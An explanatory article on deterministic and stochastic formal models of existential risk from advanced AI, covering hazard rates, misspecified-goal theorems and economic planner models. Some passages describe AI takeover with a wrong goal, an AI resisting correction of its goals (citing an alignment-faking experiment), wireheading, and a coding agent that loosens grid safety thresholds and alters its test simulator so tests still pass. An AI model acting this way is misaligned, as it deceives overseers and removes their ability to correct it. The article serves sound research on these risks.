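# Deterministic and Stochastic Formal Models of Existential Risk from Advanced AI

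## What does it mean for a model of AI catastrophe to be deterministic or stochastic?

A formal model of existential risk from advanced AI uses equations to relate the chance of an existential catastrophe to assumptions about how the technology develops and how people respond to it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of how faster technical progress affects the chance of long-run survival, uses nearly the same definition. The mathematics of these models comes from survival analysis, which actuaries use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures.

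A model is deterministic if the same starting point always leads to the same outcome, and stochastic if at least one part of it is random. Most models of AI catastrophe that people call deterministic still include a catastrophe that may or may not happen, so it is more useful to identify which parts of each model are random than to sort the models into these two categories.

### Why model something that has never happened

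Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, the way an actuary fits a mortality table to millions of deaths. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They write that there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies" to learn from, and the expert guesses they collect for the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 0 to almost 100 percent.

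So these models are poor at prediction, and the better authors do not present them as forecasts. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) says that an exact answer would depend on parameters nobody can precisely quantify, and uses simple models to show which economic forces matter. Such models can show whether a policy would be worth it under an assumed yearly risk and rate of growth.

A model's headline finding can combine assumptions with results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes some inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan assumes other inputs, such as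 computing power that doubles every six months, and fits the rest so that the model reproduces the chosen scenario. The headline finding is that the period lasts 18 months when three companies race and would last 69 months under a common rule. Only the 69 months is a result, because the 18 months was an input. Gan acknowledges this and describes the numbers as a scenario, not as an estimate of the risk.

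Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, are more doubtful about formal modelling. They list conditions that a model must meet to be informative about whether goals pursued to the extreme end in extinction. Each condition makes the model much more complicated, and they conclude that the danger, real or not, might be invisible to current scientific methods. This objection is stronger against models meant to establish that the danger exists than against those that take some level of danger as given and work out the consequences, as most of the economic models do.

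### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and survival

The **hazard rate**, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened before then. The hazard rate for 2050 is the danger that people alive in 2050 would face. It is larger than the chance, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in 2050, because the catastrophe might happen earlier. Papers use δ, λ or m for this rate, and h can stand for all of them.

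The **cumulative hazard**, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The **survival probability**, S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. When the whole course of the hazard rate is known,

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds,  S(t) = e^(−H(t)),  probability of catastrophe by time t = 1 − e^(−H(t)).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in the twelfth month matters only if no catastrophe occurred in the first eleven.

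The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. If we divide the year into short steps of length Δ, the chance of surviving each step is about 1 − hΔ, and the chance of surviving the year is the product of these chances. With twelve monthly steps, that product is 0.99¹², which leaves an 11.4 percent chance of catastrophe. As Δ approaches zero, the product approaches e^(−H), and the chance of catastrophe approaches 11.3 percent.

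The cumulative hazard H nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when both are small, but the gap widens as H grows. H can even exceed 1, since a 75 percent probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving H from that level lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. A claim that some measure "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which quantity is halved. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by measuring safety knowledge by its effect on the hazard rate, so that each addition of ln 2 to the stock of knowledge halves that rate from then on.

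Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard H over an unlimited future is finite, so the world has to be on course to grow ever safer. If the hazard rate h is constant, H grows forever, survival becomes ever less likely, and the expected wait for the catastrophe is 1/h, which is 100 years at 1 percent a year. If the rate instead starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks continuously by 5 percent a year, H over all time is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 18 percent.

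### Five places where chance can enter

An author has to decide at five separate points whether to leave something to chance or to ignorance.

| What may be fixed, random or unknown | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the catastrophe happens under the stated conditions | Certain once an AI indifferent to people controls all food and energy; or a coin toss even then |
| When it happens | On the day a particular invention arrives; or at any moment, at 1 percent a month |
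| Whether the hazard rate changes | 1 percent a year forever; or 1 percent now and 3 percent later, on a timetable known today |
| Whether the path of the hazard rate is itself random | The rate follows a known schedule of AI progress; or it follows progress that jumps unpredictably |
| What anyone knows about the parameters | Safety research halves the hazard in eight months; or in four to sixteen, with odds for each value; or in four to sixteen, with no odds |

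Models of AI catastrophe often combine deterministic and stochastic parts. Growiec and Prettner describe a deterministic scenario in which an AI that has taken over the economy cares about some good other than human consumption. It diverts all energy and materials to that good, people die, and the survival probability is zero from the outset. Whether the world reaches that scenario is uncertain, and they model this with four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work emerges (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which began well go wrong later and resist correction (p₄). The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, or about 19 percent if all four are one half. Growiec and Prettner offer such values only as illustrations because, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four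 numbers separately.

The date can be fixed too, although that is rare. In another of their scenarios, the AI's goal leaves out something people need, such as oxygen or fresh water, but the AI cannot withhold it until it discovers the right technology. Survival is certain until that date and impossible afterwards. Far more often, the date is random but everything that determines its probability is known. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and the hazard rate depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. Each pair of capability paths fixes the hazard rate at every moment, which gives a **deterministic hazard path**, but the date of the disaster is still random. Some models make the damage random as well. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the compound Poisson process from insurance, in which losses of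 random size arrive at random times.

Along a known path the hazard rate may stand still or move. Jones's 2023 model has a constant yearly rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a rate that depends on the level of technology, so that it can rise and later fall. (Danger may also come from the advance to a new level rather than from time spent at it, which leads to different advice about speed.)

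A random path is a stronger assumption, because it means that the forces behind the danger themselves change unpredictably. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build human-level AI. It lets the value of that technology follow geometric Brownian motion, a process economists commonly use for share prices, which combines steady percentage growth with random percentage shocks. But a random term in a model's equations may not affect its results. Here the thresholds at which the states deploy follow from a static comparison of payoffs, and the paper notes that the random process does not drive them.

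A model includes **parameter uncertainty** when it uses a probability distribution to describe ignorance of a parameter's value. The parameter has one true value that research might reveal, whereas a random path is not settled until events produce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a baseline of 1 percent for a one-time extinction risk, then runs simulations that draw the risk uniformly from between 0 and 2 percent. The same simulations draw the share of the risk that spending can remove from between 0 and 100 percent, and the length of the dangerous period from between 5 and 20 years.

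Under **deep uncertainty**, the author names only a range of possibilities, so they cannot be averaged and the author instead looks for a rule that holds up across the range. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides, and a regulator's promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every value the regulator cannot rule out. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) judges rules by their worst case over the ways in which a developer might learn about a technology's dangers, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) looks for limits that work whatever that learning process is. A single model can include both kinds of ignorance. In the 2024 paper, the regulator averages over what it expects to learn itself but assumes the worst about what the developer might learn, and the paper acknowledges some tension in this in a footnote.

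### Stationary and deterministic are different properties

A model is **stationary** if its hazard rate and other rules do not change with time or with the state of technology. A stationary model can be stochastic or deterministic. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, for example, the date of the catastrophe is random, and people who have survived fifty years face the same prospects as people in the first year. The oxygen scenario is deterministic but not stationary, because its outcome and date are certain but its rules change abruptly on the day of the discovery. When Growiec and Prettner assume a well-aligned, correctable AI and a hazard of zero forever, their model is both stationary and deterministic.

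In Gan's takeoff period, the date of the catastrophe is random and the hazard rate is not constant. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, so the rate averages roughly 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and 35 percent a month for the last 3. A constant rate of 7.7 percent a month would give the same 75 percent total chance of catastrophe, but the chance within the first 15 months would be 68 percent instead of 29 percent. Someone deciding when to pause would want to know which version is closer to the truth, which can't be worked out from the total.

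The terms "stationary" and "static" can mislead here. Gan calls a company's research share "stationary" when the company devotes the same fraction of its computing power to research throughout, even though the hazard changes. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use "static" for settings in which stagnation is perfectly safe, and object that this assumption fails if any risky technology already exists.

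### Who chooses, and what they care about

Hazard rates describe the danger and leave open what anyone should do about it. Whether slower research lowers the total risk depends on the hazard and on how productive safety work is. Whether a slowdown is worth its price depends on preferences as well. Economists usually settle this second matter with a **planner**, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole society. No such person exists. The device shows what a society would do if it could act as one, and so gives a standard against which to hold what companies and governments do. In Growiec and Prettner's version the planner maximises

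∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · S(t) dt,

where C(t) is consumption, u turns consumption into wellbeing, and S(t) counts each future moment only in proportion to the chance that anyone is there to enjoy it.

The factor e^(−ρt) is **discounting**: the planner gives less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. Growiec and Prettner try values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent a year. Wellbeing fifty years from now keeps 90 percent of its weight at the lowest rate and 8 percent at the highest, so at the highest rate an extinction that far off matters little to the planner. A constant hazard h has the same effect in the formula as adding h to the discount rate, because e^(−ρt) · e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ+h)t).

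**Utility curvature**, γ, also called relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. In the standard formula, the value of one more dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. When consumption doubles, that value falls to a half if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and to a quarter if γ = 2. Each doubling of consumption therefore adds the same amount of wellbeing if γ = 1, so wellbeing can grow without limit, but only half as much as the previous doubling if γ = 2, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. For this reason, γ strongly affects how large a risk of extinction a planner will accept for the sake of growth. Growiec and Prettner warn that the γ that describes how people spread consumption over their lives need not describe how humanity should treat a risk to its existence, and they call this "uncharted territory".

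Real developers are not planners, mainly because of an **externality**, which is a harm (or benefit) to others that a decision-maker has no reason to count. Gan applies the idea to the hazard rate. A catastrophe that starts at any one company destroys what every company has at stake, so with three equal companies, each counts only a third of the companies' losses from the hazard that its own speed adds. Even if the three cooperated perfectly, they would still not be a planner, because their joint stake leaves out their customers and everyone else.

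## Can a model show that catastrophe must follow?

A model is deterministic in the strict sense if catastrophe is certain once its conditions hold, either at once or on a fixed date. Researchers have built a few models of advanced AI that meet or nearly meet this standard. All of them describe a very capable system that pursues a goal different from what people want. Because the certainty is conditional, how alarming the models are depends on how likely their conditions are.

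### An AI in control with the wrong goal

Growiec and Prettner set time zero at the moment an AI takes over the important decisions in the economy. From then on, the AI solves the same kind of problem as the planner, except that it may maximise something other than human consumption. They describe five ways this can go wrong. In one, the hazard rate rises gradually as the economy grows. In the other four, people's fate changes on a single day.

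In the starkest case, the AI cares only about some other good, such as paperclips, so nobody survives the takeover.

The goal can also be nearly right. Suppose human consumption C consists of two goods, C₁ and C₂, and the AI's goal includes only C₁. The AI has to keep to a budget:

growth of capital = output − C₁ − C₂ − wear and tear on existing capital.

Each unit of C₂ adds nothing to the AI's goal and uses up output that the AI could have invested to make more C₁ later. The AI therefore cuts C₂ to the lowest level it can, usually zero. If C₂ is fresh water or air at a survivable temperature, everyone dies. The deaths follow from a further assumption that people need some minimum of C₂ to live. The equations alone do not imply them, because Growiec and Prettner write C = C₁ + C₂, so more C₁ could make up for missing C₂.

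The oxygen scenario is a variant of this case in which the date of extinction depends on technology. The AI cannot supply C₁ without C₂ until a time that Growiec and Prettner call t_tech, perhaps because its factories can at first run only in air that people can breathe. The survival probability S(t) drops from 1 to 0 at that moment, so humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is exactly t_tech.

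A goal can also include too much. The AI may value both human consumption and some good that happens to be lethal, such as bacteria that help turn biomass into energy, or a blissful, addictive drug that nobody had encountered when the AI's values became fixed. People live until the AI starts to produce that good, and then S(t) again drops from 1 to 0.

In the remaining case, the AI stops working. It might modify itself to register unlimited reward without doing its job, which researchers call wireheading, or it might expect a future worse than nothing and switch itself off. By then people depend on factories and computers they cannot run or repair, and they have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and during violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether this would be an existential catastrophe, so in this case the model fixes the date but does not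 guarantee the drop to zero.

No ordinary hazard rate makes the probability of survival drop from one to zero on a single date. Since S = e^(−H), survival reaches zero only when the cumulative hazard H becomes infinite, so the hazard rate h has to be zero until the date and then infinite for an instant. Growiec and Prettner also have no equation for the date. They do not model how the AI makes discoveries, so t_tech could be one year or a thousand.

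### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

The omitted-good case comes from earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) when it becomes harmful to optimise a goal that covers only some of what people value. They assumed that real goals are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had defended that premise in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) by comparing an AI's goal to a contract. Contracts never cover every situation, and economists regard the gaps as unavoidable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to regard misspecified goals likewise as a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering.

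Two goods are enough to show the model's mechanism. An AI divides ten units of resources between gadgets and food. People's wellbeing is ln(gadgets) + ln(food), but the AI's goal counts only gadgets.

| Gadgets | Food | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

At first the AI makes people better off, because they had too few gadgets. Past the even split, each extra gadget lowers wellbeing, because the lost food matters more than the gadget. The AI still gains slightly by taking almost all the remaining food. Each further tenfold cut in food lowers wellbeing by another 2.3, so wellbeing can fall without limit.

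Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version, for any number of goods and any goal that omits at least one of them. In their model, people want more of every good and resources are limited. The AI eventually pushes wellbeing below any given level if two conditions hold. One is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, so that no abundance of one good can make up for endless losses of another. If this condition fails, an AI could pursue some incomplete goal forever while wellbeing keeps returning to a tolerable level.

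The other condition is that the omitted good can fall far enough. In the example, suppose something prevents the AI from cutting food below two units. People end up with eight gadgets and two units of food, and their wellbeing is 2.8, higher than at the start. A lower limit on the omitted goods thus reverses the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show whether such limits exist in the real world.

The theorem also concerns wellbeing rather than survival. Growiec and Prettner derive extinction from it by choosing an omitted good that people cannot live without. They present the lethal-good case as an adaptation of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work too, but it is their own addition, since people in the original model always want more of every good.

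Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad result. The first is to require the AI to leave every omitted good as it found it, so that any progress towards its goal is a gain for people. They concede that this is hard when there are many omitted goods and nobody knows what they all are. The second is to let people revise the goal along the way. In the example, people would ask for gadgets while gadgets are scarce and halt the AI at five and five, which is the best possible outcome.

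Revising the AI's goal works only if the AI does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not hinder them from changing the goal. If it might destroy a great deal of a good that its goal omits for a trivial gain in something else, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Capability and a fixed objective

In the two-good example, the designers made one identifiable mistake, which they could have fixed by adding food to the list. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify before a goal was safe to give to a very capable AI.

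In the model, the designer has true preferences over outcomes and gives the AI a proxy that scores every possible outcome. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The AI then learns how its environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected score.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its expected value, judged by the designer's true preferences, falls below a threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It knows nothing about the world, so it falls over and lies there, and life goes on as before. The lower level is that of a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal, which would be far more dangerous because it would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest,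 and the result might look like nothing people have ever known. Catastrophe in this sense is not the same as extinction, although extinction could qualify.

Random or simple behaviour is safe in this model because serious harm takes skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acts at random, it will probably never write a change that the engineers accept. If it is highly capable and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests, it can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the danger of a huge blackout rises. The engineers could patch this loophole once they knew of it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that random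 or simple behaviour is safe in the settings they have in mind.

Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must contain. If the AI's expected performance reaches the threshold, then

bits of information about the designer's preferences ≥ (1/p) × D.

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable AI would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Here p is the highest of these probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the threshold with roughly what a random goal would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

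The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. In a simple case Marklund and colleagues use to explain the proof, outcomes fall at random into many groups, and only one group is attainable. The AI will choose that group's highest-scoring outcome, so the proxy must give a safe outcome the top score in a large share of the groups. Suppose there are a million groups, one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the AI should reach a safe outcome half the time. The formula for this simple case gives about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in total.

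Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the text of one novel, and developers could easily supply that. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that a description of one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. For the simple formula to yield even half a terabyte per group, only about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) could be safe. That is not absurd, since almost every conceivable arrangement of matter contains no people at all. But nobody has measured it, and the million groups would need half a megabyte on one assumption and half a million terabytes on the other. (A small minimum would not show that safety is easy, because the true requirement could be far higher.)

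The theorem has two other premises. The first is that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. The second is that the designer's preferences about different outcomes are independent, so that learning how bad one blackout would be reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the second premise as a limitation, and they prove a version in which similar outcomes form clusters that people value equally. The requirement then depends on how hard it is to reach a cluster instead of a single outcome. They argue that it would stay very large, but they assume that the outcomes within a cluster are either all attainable or all out of reach. That seems doubtful for broad clusters, because a capable AI could bring about some future with a working grid much more easily than one exact sequence of computer logs.

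Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can do good if the AI pursues it weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. An AI that starts with several harmless default behaviours and pursues the proxy weakly becomes slightly more likely to choose the ones that score well. These are better on average if the proxy reflects the designer's preferences even faintly. If the AI pursues the proxy strongly, it can reach extreme outcomes where a high score no longer means that people would approve. Developers already limit how strongly a language model pursues a proxy when they keep it close to its pretrained version or stop its training early. The theorem guarantees that some level of optimisation is helpful but gives no method for finding it, and a more restricted AI may also be less useful.

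### From the theorems to the world

The dispute over these results is mostly about whether people could correct an AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow people to revise the goal, which avoids the catastrophe under the right conditions. Marklund and colleagues fix the objective in advance and name continual updating as an open problem, although they think it should do better than a fixed proxy. Growiec and Prettner argue that correction will be impossible after a takeover, because AI capabilities would by then be growing much faster than human ones and people could not regain control. An AI with almost any goal would also have a reason to resist changes to that goal, since it would be less likely to achieve its present goal if it started pursuing a different one.

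As evidence that AI systems may resist changes to their values, Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The experiment supports this claim, but it does not show whether a future system would succeed against people determined to change it. Growiec and Prettner's equations cannot show this either, because whether the AI accepts correction is one of the inputs.

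Real systems may also not maximise anything in the way these models require. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". But developers often train a system for a limited period and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. They note that such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective while in use, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work. The omitted-good models also assume that the AI treats whatever its goal omits as worthless. People who sign incomplete contracts do not behave like that, because they also weigh the downsides of doing what their community considers wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need the technical means to do the same.

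The theorems establish what happens under their stated conditions. Even if every premise is plausible, they do not give a probability of catastrophe, because the probability of those conditions must be estimated separately. If an uncorrectable AI with a lethal omission in its goal has a 10 percent chance of taking control, this route adds 10 percentage points to the total risk. Growiec and Prettner estimate such probabilities with a probability tree.

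In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the environment, the designer's preferences and the final outcome are all random even under the stated conditions, and the theorem concerns an average over them. An AI that achieves a value of 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half averages 0.45, so it counts as catastrophic under a threshold of 0.5 even though half its outcomes are good.

The theorems don't show when catastrophe would happen either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that wellbeing "eventually" falls, but they measure time by the progress of the optimisation rather than in calendar years. Marklund and colleagues' model doesn't include time at all, because the AI makes a single choice that leads to a single outcome.

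Only Growiec and Prettner's deterministic model has a fixed date for the arrival of the lethal technology. For anyone who doesn't know that date, it is an uncertain parameter, and the model again has an ordinary hazard rate. If the technology is sure to arrive within 50 years and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the survival probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and the hazard rate rises from 2 percent a year at the start to 10 percent a year after 40 years. If the arrival date instead follows an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant.

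## What follows if the yearly risk is assumed constant?

The simplest way to model a catastrophe is to assume a constant hazard rate, h. This number fully specifies the risk, and only the date of the catastrophe is random.

The expected wait until catastrophe is 1/h, which is the survival probability e^(−ht) added up over all future time. This average is a little misleading because a few possible histories that last several centuries pull it up. At 1 percent a year, the expected wait is 100 years, but the chance of catastrophe passes one half after (ln 2)/h, or 69 years, and the chance of lasting the full century is only 37 percent. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and a hazard rate ten times smaller gives the same odds for 10,000 years. Lowering h postpones the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it as long as h stays constant and above zero.

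Philosophers have used this arithmetic to ask how much making one century safer is worth, and economists to ask how long a society should run a technology that makes people rich but might kill everyone.

### The value of one safer century

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works with a model he credits to Toby Ord, another philosopher. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v. Each century also carries the same chance r of extinction, after which there is no more value. Both numbers are known, and only the century of extinction is random. The expected value of the future is

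W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The factor (1 − r)/r is the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive. It is 4 if the risk is 20 percent per century and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people remove this century's risk entirely and leave all later risks as they were. They are then certain to get this century's value, v, followed by the same prospects as before, worth W. The total is v + W, so the gain is v, whatever r is. A higher risk makes it more likely that removing it prevents a catastrophe, but it also shortens the expected future that is saved, and the two effects cancel. If people instead cut the risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v + W = v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which means that halving a 20 percent risk and halving a 2 percent risk are both worth v/2.

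Thorstad aims this result at people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20 percent this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In the simple model, the first belief doesn't support the second, because the value of reducing this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is and can't exceed the value of one century of human life. An action that cuts the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of that century's value, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

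He then makes the model more favourable to risk reduction in several ways. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by a tenth of its level.

| Assumption | Value of a cut by fraction f | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value of a century grows in proportion to time | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
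| The cut lasts for all future centuries | (f/(1 − f)) × v/r | 0.56v | 56v |

Outside the simple model, the same proportional cut in risk is worth far less in a more dangerous world, so only people who think the risk is already small will calculate a large value for it.

### Is a constant rate believable over millennia?

The natural reply is that the risk need not stay the same. Thorstad regards this as the best way out for his opponents. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk is high for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. The value of cutting this century's risk is then mostly

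fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe future.

The first factor is the added chance of surviving this century, and the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 16v. (One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries, but the formula and the paper's table give 16.) If the high risk lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4v. Similarly, someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend heavily on safety, but someone who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and does better to enjoy the time left.

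So the perils must be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect this. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting them all would make a government care about at most twenty times as many people. That is a large gain, but the hypothesis needs a much larger one. (He also disputes an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety, which depends on how risk grows with technology.)

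Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, relies partly on that possibility. A well-meaning AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might permanently suppress the other dangers. The reply also distinguishes **state risk**, which accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from **transition risk**, which comes from the advance to a new technology. Nuclear war is a state risk. Superintelligent AI may be mostly a transition risk, in which case assuming a constant yearly rate means counting a one-time danger every year.

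The reply's other main objection concerns uncertainty about the risk. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. That implies a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the yearly risk is at most 0.01 percent. If 0.01 percent and Stern's figure are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the case in which the lower figure is right. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Richard Yetter Chappell likewise argues that people should spread their credence over several possibilities, including a time of perils.

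The reply suggests a 5 or 10 percent probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, a figure its author calls "just my subjective judgement". If there is a 5 percent chance that the risk falls from 20 percent to 0.1 percent after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20 percent forever, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.1v. That is eleven times its value in the simple model but far from astronomical. If the later risk is 0.01 percent instead, the value is about 10v. The reply does show that a constant rate is a poor default for very long periods. Whether reducing risk has astronomical value then depends on how low the later risk would be, and there is very little evidence about that.

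### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones applies a constant hazard over a much shorter period, which is easier to defend. His paper, published in its final form in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, models an AI that raises consumption at a rate g while it runs and carries an extinction hazard h. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption per person starts at c₀, reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and stays there forever if humanity survives, which is the only random outcome in the model.

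With N people, a discount rate ρ and wellbeing u(c), expected welfare is

e^(−hT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI for a moment longer raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also adds a chance h of losing all of u(c). The planner stops when the gain and the loss are equal:

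u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N and ρ cancel because the gain and the loss both fall on everyone and on all future years.

Jones estimates the current value of a year of life from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. It is about $250,000, or roughly six years of average consumption at about $40,000 a year. If growth is 10 percent and the hazard rate is 1 percent, the ratio g/h is 10, so the planner should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility. In the table, today's consumption is 1.

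| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the end | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. With γ = 2, life becomes more valuable in proportion to consumption, so the planner stops after consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

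If the hazard is 2 percent a year, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever the curvature. Under log utility, raising the hazard from 1 to 2 percent therefore cuts the optimal time to run the AI from forty years to zero. Jones says both hazard rates are "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell them apart.

Under log utility, the rule also has the stranger consequence that the cumulative hazard the planner accepts, H = hT = 1 − 6h/g, rises as the technology becomes safer. With a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, until people are about 1.2 million times richer, and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2 and the same hazard, the planner stops after 11 years, at a total risk of about 5 percent. The 140-year result is hard to take seriously as advice, because it follows from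 the assumption that each doubling of consumption is as good as the last.

Poorer people should be more willing to take the risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, a year of life at half the average American consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. A society at that level would run the AI for about five years even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, and would accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

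### A single gamble, with longer lives as the prize

Jones's richer model replaces the hazard rate with a one-time risk. Society either adopts the AI forever or never does, and adoption immediately kills everyone with probability p. If people survive, growth and mortality follow known paths. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10 percent or infinite, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half. The table shows the largest p at which the planner would adopt the AI.

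| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, infinite consumption is barely better than 10 percent growth, because wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption rises and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. The wellbeing gained from longer lives has no such ceiling. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones describes their effect as a jump in acceptable risk from 4 percent to "25 percent or even more".

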